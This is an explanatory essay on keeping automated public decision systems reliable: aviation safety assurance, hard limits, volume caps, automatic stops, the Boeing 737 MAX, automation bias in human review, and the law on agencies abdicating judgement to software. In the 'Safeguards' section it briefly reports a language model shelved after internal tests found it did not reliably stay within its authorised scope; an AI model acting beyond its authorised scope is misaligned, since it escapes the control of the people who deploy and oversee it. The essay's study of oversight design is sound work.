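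Engineers can instead divide the target between parts they can test. Suppose a part fails once in 100,000 hours, and its backup has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken at that moment. If the two failures are independent, the part fails without a working backup about once in a billion hours. A manufacturer could test the first figure by running 100 copies of the part for about four months.

Software faults are harder to handle in this way, because they are mistakes in the design and every copy has them. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so for these systems it relies on "development assurance", a controlled process for preventing and finding design errors. The manufacturer writes down what the system must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them and limits the effects of any fault. Engineers also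 ask what would happen if each part failed, and what could cause each possible disaster.

This evidence is weaker than a measured failure rate, because a careful process can still miss a mistake. It is also difficult to produce for a large language model, whose answers engineers can't trace to written requirements. But a complicated system may have only a few ways to fail. The FAA gives the example of software that predicts dangerous changes in the wind. The software is complex, but it can fail only by giving false alerts, giving misleading information or stopping its predictions. A public body can make an opaque model's failures easier to predict by restricting what the model can do.

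### Safeguards

Hard limits restrict a system's actions, whatever its output. A benefits program could be allowed to approve a claim or send it to a caseworker, but not to end a payment, change bank details or delete a record. The agency should enforce these limits through access rights, because a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Hard limits address harmful actions that nobody thought to test for. They also address a system's failure to stay within its authorised scope, which an error rate on set tasks does not measure. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

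A permitted action can still do great harm if the system repeats it thousands of times. Caps on volume and speed limit that harm. If a program can refuse at most 200 claims a day and staff notice a fault after ten working days, it can't have wrongly refused more than 2,000 people. Without a cap, it might refuse 100,000 in one night. The cap has to cover the whole system, because 50 copies with a limit of 200 each could refuse 10,000 a day. Caps cause delays when claims surge, so an agency might limit refusals more strictly than approvals.

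Automatic stops can limit the harm a failing system does before an official decides to act. Suppose a program normally refuses 5% of 1,000 claims a day, or about 50. The agency could halt it whenever refusals pass 80 in a day, which would happen by chance less than once in a century if claims are independent. This stop would catch a sudden large fault but would usually miss one that wrongly refused ten extra people a day. The agency also has to decide what happens after a stop. A benefits system can keep making existing payments while staff investigate, but a driverless car that stops in a fast lane may create a new danger, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight.

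Rollback addresses bad updates by returning to an earlier version of the software and reversing the changes that the faulty version made. It requires the agency to keep both the old version and a record of what each decision changed, because reinstalling the old version alone won't restore payments that the faulty one ended. Rollback can't undo effects outside the system, such as an eviction.

An independent fallback can take over if the main system fails. It might be a simple fixed-rule program that continues last month's payments from a separate copy of the records. The agency has to check it regularly, because a fallback can break without anyone noticing, and with annual tests it could stay broken for months. In aviation, one way to satisfy the FAA on such hidden failures is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once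 in 100,000 hours would therefore need checking at least every 100 hours.

Staff who can run the process by hand are the last resort when both programs fail or when a situation arises that neither can handle. If each caseworker can decide 100 claims a month, an agency that receives 10,000 a month would need 100 caseworkers to take over completely. With only 30, its backlog would grow by 7,000 claims a month, so it should decide in advance whose claims come first. Caseworkers lose skills they don't use, so the agency could have them decide a random share of ordinary claims without the software. This would also provide a current measure of human error.

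### How a common cause defeats redundancy

Having several safeguards helps much less if one event can disable them together. Suppose a main system and its backup each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. With p as the chance that one system fails and β as the share of failures with a common cause, engineers use the approximation

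chance that both fail ≈ βp + p²

Here βp is one in a million and p² is one in 100 million. The common cause makes a double failure about 100 times more likely, although it accounts for only 1% of each system's failures. A third system vulnerable to the same power cut would hardly help, because the βp term would remain.

The FAA lists causes that can make several systems fail together, including fire, loss of power, maintenance mistakes, errors in the original requirements, and a sensor that supplies several systems. If a manufacturer can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the whole set as a single failure. Public bodies could use the same rule. A benefits agency's fallback isn't independent if it reads the same corrupted income records as the main program, and neither is a caseworker who sees those records on her screen. A second company's language model may not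 be independent either, because models often make correlated errors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart after the same automated system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the plane handle like its predecessors. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push it down. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training.

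The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Lion Air's plane had a second-hand replacement that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. If they corrected the plane with the electric controls, MCAS could act again after five seconds. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

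Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and switch off the electric motor that moved the tail, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 recommendations. Had Boeing classified it as catastrophic, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

Boeing tested that assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real flights, the false reading made the pilots' control columns shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The sensor was a common cause, because it triggered the dangerous automation, called MCAS, and made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong. Many of the pilots had never heard of MCAS. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed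 did not know how powerful MCAS had become, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. US guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. Boeing did not give the test result to the FAA.

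The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who checked the company's compliance on the regulator's behalf. Delegation is practical because the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner and manufacturers know their designs best. But these employees depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. The committee cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. According to a 2019 *New York Times* investigation, the FAA eventually handed approval of MCAS to Boeing as well.

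After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and reminded pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail. It estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The backup failed in conditions that the fault had helped to create. China grounded the MAX the day after the crash, and the FAA did so two days later.

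The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months, and US passenger flights resumed the next month. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and turns itself off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the sensors show the nose too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots now train for the failure in a simulator.

Congress changed the certification process in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. With limited exceptions, it must also review assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical systems. The FAA now tells manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and have time to act, and to consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. The agency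 still doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. If specialists judge that the warning is clear and the workload reasonable, manufacturers may assume in their safety analysis that pilots will respond correctly.

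## How well human review catches automated errors

Boeing relied on pilots to notice when MCAS went wrong and switch off the motor it controlled. Similarly, a benefits agency may rely on caseworkers to check its software's decisions before they take effect. Each check is itself a decision, and a caseworker can get it wrong by approving an incorrect decision or changing a correct one.

### The reviewer's own mistakes

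In the worked example, the software makes 590 errors in 10,000 claims and gets the other 9,410 right. Let e be its error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and w the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly override. Out of N claims,

errors left after review = N × [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w]

Suppose reviewers wrongly override 3% of correct decisions.

| | Errors missed | New errors | Total left |
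|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 590 | 0 | 590 |
| **Reviewers catch 60% of errors** | 236 | 282 | 518 |
| **Reviewers catch 30% of errors** | 413 | 282 | 695 |

Reviewers who override 3% of the 9,410 correct decisions introduce about 282 errors. To break even, they must catch 282 of the 590 automated errors, or about 48%. If they catch only 30%, they correct 177 errors and leave claimants worse off than no review would.

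In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

d / w > (1 − e) / e

When the software's error rate is 5.9%, review reduces total errors only if reviewers are more than about 16 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one. If an update cuts the error rate to 1%, they must be more than 99 times as likely. In 10,000 decisions, the reviewers who caught 60% of errors would then leave 337 errors, compared with 100 from the software alone. The agency should then stop using them this way, even though they are no worse at their job than before.

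The agency can do much better by reviewing only refusals, because more than a third of them are wrong. The software refuses 1,490 people, 540 of them wrongly. If reviewers again catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 3% of the correct refusals, they correct 324 wrongful refusals and create about 29 wrongful payments. About 295 errors remain, and the expected loss falls from 5,500 to about 2,300, compared with about 4,800 if they review every claim.

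### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result from it. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the system gave no alert.

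Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting automated errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

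The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An agency creates the same problem if its caseworkers can accept a refusal with one click but must write a page to overturn it.

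People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) calls this algorithm aversion and distinguishes it from automation bias. In the studies that Green reviews, people who depart from an algorithm's advice usually do so in the wrong cases. About 90% of the bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did worse than the algorithm they were overriding. An agency therefore can't solve the problem by telling reviewers to be more sceptical, because they would override more correct decisions as well as catch more errors.

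People struggle to stay alert for something that seldom happens. A caseworker who reviews 40 claims a day would encounter two or three errors a day at an error rate of 5.9%, but only about one every five weeks at 0.1%. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of monitoring a fleet of driverless cars, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

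The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one, and that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

### When agreeing is the safer choice

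Reviewers have their own interests to protect. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she may get all the blame if she ignored a tool's recommendation to detain him. If the tool recommended release, she can share the blame with whoever designed it.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates this kind of influence from the information that software provides. Judges in Kentucky could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to set cash bail for anyone rated low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. If judges used the algorithm only to predict misconduct, their decisions should not have changed.

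Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which did not get the new recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by 50% relative to their earlier level. Part of this increase occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk cut-off.

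She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need an algorithm to see that these defendants are low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright says the results are consistent with recommendations reducing the consequences judges face for mistakes. She did not observe what the judges thought about blame, and some may have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted. The effect also varies by place, since the judge in the Wisconsin trial hardly responded to the tool's advice. More lenient bail may also have been an improvement. But a caseworker who feels safer agreeing with the software has a reason to approve its wrongful refusals too.

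### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

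They repeated the exercise in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| **Whichever did better alone, people or AI** | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 review, AI helped people on average, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (effect size +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54).

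One of the experiments in that review shows the pattern clearly. An AI with 73% accuracy helped people with two different tasks.

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds** | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the more an agency's software outperforms its caseworkers, the stronger the case for using it, and the less those caseworkers can add by checking it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most public bodies arrange human checks.

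Results differ widely between the experiments behind each average, so neither average predicts what will happen at a particular agency. The 2026 figures also need some caution because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Still, the follow-up reached the same conclusion as the earlier review from an almost entirely different set of studies.

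Many policies require software to explain its output so that reviewers can spot mistakes. The 2024 review found no significant benefit from explanations, while the 2026 review found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that may account for the mixed results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check "Refused because the March payslip shows $2,400", but a list of 15 factors that contributed to a risk score is hard to check and may only make the score look more convincing.

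In the 2026 review, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The best evidence on dividing work this way comes from a large medical trial.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this process or to one in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but it never cleared a woman by itself.

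Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading and screening found 29% more cancers. The main test was how many cancers each process missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

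| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of cancers that screening found** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Share of women without cancer correctly cleared** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI-supported process still passed because the trial's preset limit was a 20% increase. The improvement in the share of cancers found was statistically significant, and it did not come from recalling more healthy women.

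MASAI tested the scores and the marks together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. A benefits agency could copy the basic design by using a score to decide how much staff time a claim gets, while leaving the decision to caseworkers. It would also have to follow up on claims after they were decided. The Swedish researchers could find missed cancers because some women who had been cleared later became ill and saw a doctor, but an eligible claimant who gives up after a refusal leaves no such record.

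### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most evidence suggests people can't do the checking these policies require. He also argues that by treating oversight as a safeguard anyway, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems and to blame junior staff when something goes wrong.

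Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated properly, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

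Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, it has to be good enough for that purpose.

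He would make agencies justify a system before they use it, and he would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. People should decide alone when the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs much discretion. Decisions should be mostly automated when the algorithm is reliable and they need little discretion. Too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

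An agency that wanted human oversight would have to show that it works, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. It would publish its reasons and evidence, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology.

Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, noting that operators have caught automated errors in some studies. They argue that an overseer can reduce risk if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions (including her attention), and the right intentions. They also describe a design in which software produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person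 chooses from the list. This design has improved accuracy on some tasks.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include in oversight the person who checks each decision, developers who watch for declining performance across many cases, and compliance officers who can require changes. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This broader view answers part of Green's criticism, which concerns people who judge individual outputs. For example, a developer who notices that refusals have doubled may find a fault that a caseworker could not see in a single file.

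*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that most work on oversight focuses on the official. Even if the official uses the software well, the person being judged may have no chance to understand or question the decision.

Green's proposal puts the whole burden of proof on software, so it could protect a human process that makes more errors. But he is right that a law is inadequate if it requires a human reviewer without requiring anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. Reviewers could comply with such a law even while increasing the number of errors from 590 to 695.

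### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need to rely on the last exception.

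An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the software produces. European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. The agency said the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose caseworkers nearly always refuse people with high risk scores, even though a caseworker signs every refusal.

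The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some with low ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to its *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

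Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, 2026). Uber has appealed (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). If the fine stands, it will show that even temporary decisions can count as significant when they stop someone earning. It will give less guidance on how thorough a review must be, because the authority found no review at all.

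A right to human review also depends on people knowing about it. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents were unaware of it. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

Britain has already relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Under rules in force since February 2026, organisations can automate more of their significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them contest the decisions and get a human review. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would cover many disability claims. Under the rules, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful" human involvement.

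Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

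These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Being aware of automation bias does little to prevent it, if Green is right about the limits of training. Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer caught 60% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, 16% would get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because two people looking at the same misleading photograph tend to make the same mistake.

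### When review helps

A reviewer is most useful when she has information the software lacks. If she sees only the income figure that the program used, she can check the arithmetic but not whether the figure is right. MiDAS investigators had this problem with averaged wages. A caseworker who can look at the payslips or phone the claimant is much more likely to find such an error.

A reviewer needs enough time to use the information she is given. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can do 40 in an eight-hour day. If her manager sets a target of 80, she has six minutes for each check and will probably meet the target by accepting more of the software's decisions.

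Reviewers with the power to override a system also need to be free to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not hurt a reviewer's career, which can easily happen if an agency judges staff by how many cases they finish. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it. An agency could instead ask reviewers for a short reason, such as the document that supports a refusal, whether they agree with the system or override it.

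Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. An agency could send them the results of appeals and of independent checks on a random sample of their decisions, including those where they agreed with the software.

Planting test errors provides faster feedback. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A benefits agency could add made-up claims with known errors to a caseworker's queue, along with some correct ones to measure how often she wrongly overrides the software. The tests would also make errors more common in her queue, which should help her stay alert. The planted errors have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because obvious ones would make her seem better at catching errors than she is.

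The agency needs a fair number of tests to tell whether a reviewer helps. In the worked example, the break-even catch rate is 48%. If a reviewer catches 12 errors out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, so she might be doing more harm than good. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range is about 50% to 69%, and even the low end is just above break-even.

Research cited by both Green and *Trusting the Tool* found that reviewers over-rely on software less when they decide before seeing its answer. But each reviewer then has to assess the whole claim, so the agency saves no staff time. The agency could use this method for refusals, where errors do the most harm, and for a random sample of other claims.

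Routine review saves work only if checking an answer takes less effort than producing one. A caseworker can confirm in a minute that a payslip shows the income the software used. But to check whether someone is too ill to work, she may have to read the entire medical file, as she would without the software. If the agency gives her only a minute for that too, she can do little except agree with the software.

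## When reliance on automation becomes abdication

A caseworker who gets one minute to check a medical file will probably sign whatever the software recommends. The refusal letter carries her name, but she hasn't judged whether the claimant is too ill to work, and perhaps nobody else has either. An agency that decides claims this way has abdicated, because it keeps formal responsibility for the decisions but no longer exercises the judgement the law requires.

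### Abdication, delegation, advice and error

Public bodies can usually share out their work lawfully. Suppose a statute lets a minister license care homes. If it also lets her authorise an official to grant licences, and she does, she has delegated the decision and the official exercises the judgement. If an inspector recommends refusing a licence and she considers the recommendation before deciding, she has relied on advice. If she considers everything relevant and still refuses a good home, she has made an error. She abdicates if she signs every recommendation unread, because the statute gives her the decision and she is not making it.

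A public body can abdicate and be right, or decide properly and be wrong.

| | The refusal is correct | The refusal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **An official weighed the case** | Proper decision | Plain error |
| **An official signed whatever the software produced** | Abdication without an error | Abdication with an error |

Even a correct refusal is open to objection if nobody considered it. An agency that has stopped judging its software's output won't notice when an update makes that output worse. Regardless of consequences, a claimant is also entitled to the judgement of the body to which the legislature gave the decision, much as a defendant with a right to a jury can insist on one even if a judge would be more accurate. English courts protect this entitlement only weakly, because since 2015 they have normally had to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the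 same without the unlawful conduct.

Abdication is hard to prove. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates could sift the evidence for him. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that judges should not normally question an official about how he reached his conclusion. People who suspect abdication therefore have to infer it from records, such as those showing how often officials depart from the software's recommendations.

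A low override rate is evidence of abdication only if a separate check shows that the software makes enough errors that careful reviewers would override it more often. Suppose the software gets 5.9% of claims wrong and careful reviewers catch 30% of the errors. They would then correct about 18 decisions in every 1,000, and the chance that they would correct none is less than one in 50 million. But if the software's error rate were only 0.1%, the same reviewers would correct nothing in about three out of four batches of 1,000.

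### What courts require

In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court considered a rule that let new telephone companies lease parts of an established company's network if they could not compete properly without them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had let state regulators make much of the decision about where this was the case. The court held that an agency can usually delegate to its own staff unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but needs positive evidence of Congress's permission to delegate to outsiders, even other public bodies. Outsiders may have different goals, and the public can't easily tell who is responsible for what they decide. The agency can still ask outsiders for facts and advice, but it can't "rubber-stamp" their decisions and call them advice.

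*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for groups such as rural households and schools. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs every quarter, and these estimates determine how much telephone companies must pay. The challengers argued that the FCC had handed government power to a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the company works under the FCC's rules and can't make policy, and the FCC can replace its figures. The Court found that the FCC kept the final decision even though the figures take effect automatically if it does nothing for 14 days.

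Neither case involved software. After *Consumers' Research*, an agency that writes the rules and can change the result probably keeps enough control to satisfy the Constitution, even if it nearly always accepts the result. But the company in that case mainly estimated costs, and deciding whether a claimant is too ill to work takes much more judgement. Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 that handing decisions to an algorithm is less worrying than handing them to a private company, because an algorithm has no interests of its own. They are right about the calculation, but a software supplier does have interests, and it may choose what a model predicts or how high a score leads to a refusal. An agency that accepts such choices without examining them has let an outsider make policy.

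Under British courts' rule against fettering discretion, a body with a power to choose can't bind itself in advance to always choose the same way. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, so a company that had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing roughly £20 each got nothing. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the ministry had been willing to listen to arguments for an exception. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on good farmland whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned a refusal because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An agency that refuses every application with a risk score above a threshold, and won't hear arguments for an exception, is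 open to the same criticism.

The duty to inquire comes from *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976). A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out a plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock said a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Courts have since held that they will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

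Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty should cover AI. An official who relies substantially on a system's recommendation should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. This would help people who fall outside Britain's data-protection safeguards for solely automated decisions because an official was meaningfully involved.

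According to Huq, the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the usual standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the usual standard can already become more demanding as an official relies more on the system, because information about its reliability then matters more.

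Suppose an agency read the supplier's accuracy report but did no testing of its own. Under the usual standard, a court might accept this if it thought some reasonable agency would have done the same. More searching review would let the court decide for itself whether the agency should have tested the system on the claims it handles. Craig's approach seems better for decisions about essential benefits, because the agency can test the system and the claimant can't. But both are scholars' proposals, and judges may be reluctant to rule on how much software testing is enough.

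Under Australian law, an automated output may not count as a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered information into a computer, which produced a template letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office later said it had never agreed to cancel the rest of the interest. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and that the officer had not done so about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that the law had to adapt to decisions that no human mind had made.

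On the majority's view, a citizen may be unable to hold an agency to an automated promise, or may find that an automated refusal is not a "decision" they can challenge. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. This protects the right to challenge the output, but it also attributes to the official a judgement that nobody made.

### Five tests

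These cases suggest five tests for a public body that relies on automation:

1. It has lawful authority to use the system for this decision.
2. It has inquired into how reliable the system is.
3. It can depart from the system's output.
4. It can give reasons for the result.
5. It can detect a failure and stop the system.

Lawful authority comes first because an accurate system can't give a public body a power it doesn't have. Averaging would have been an unlawful basis for the Robodebt debts even if every letter had gone out on time and every sum had been right. A statute can provide the authority directly, as Britain's Social Security Act 1998 does by letting a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. But a legislature can authorise a terrible system, so lawful authority isn't enough by itself.

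*Tameside* implies that officials should inquire into a system's reliability. An official who can't examine every case needs another reason to trust the result, and the obvious one is evidence of how the system performs on similar cases. That evidence must cover the version in use and the people it will affect. The amount of testing should depend on how much harm an error could do and how much staff will rely on the output, since testing every minor tool this thoroughly would be wasteful.

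The power to depart from the output is harder to defend, because people who override software often make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges in the earlier study did. But this test applies to the public body and doesn't require every caseworker to be able to override the software. An agency could send unusual cases to a small team, record the reasons for each departure and check a sample. The agency needs the power to depart because no designer foresees every case, and because the rule against fettering discretion requires it wherever the law gives a choice. If the law gives no choice, the agency only has to be able to correct wrong data and faulty programming.

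Claimants need reasons so they can show where a decision went wrong. Calo and Citron describe a Houston school district that used a private company's secret algorithm to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and relied on the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. A federal court found that this violated due process because teachers could not reproduce or challenge their scores. The district had never audited the system, and an error in one teacher's score could change all the others. A benefits refusal should give reasons specific enough for the claimant to find a mistake, so the general description of a system that Coglianese and Lai have in mind isn't enough. The stated reasons must also be the real ones, since a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any result.

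Being able to detect failure and stop a system matters because a good decision to adopt it can go out of date. In Australia, an automated system for enforcing jobseekers' obligations led to unlawful cancellations of benefits after the law changed but the system was not updated. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* says agencies should keep testing that automated decisions match the law. Regulators also need to be able to detect failures in other organisations' products and stop their use, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

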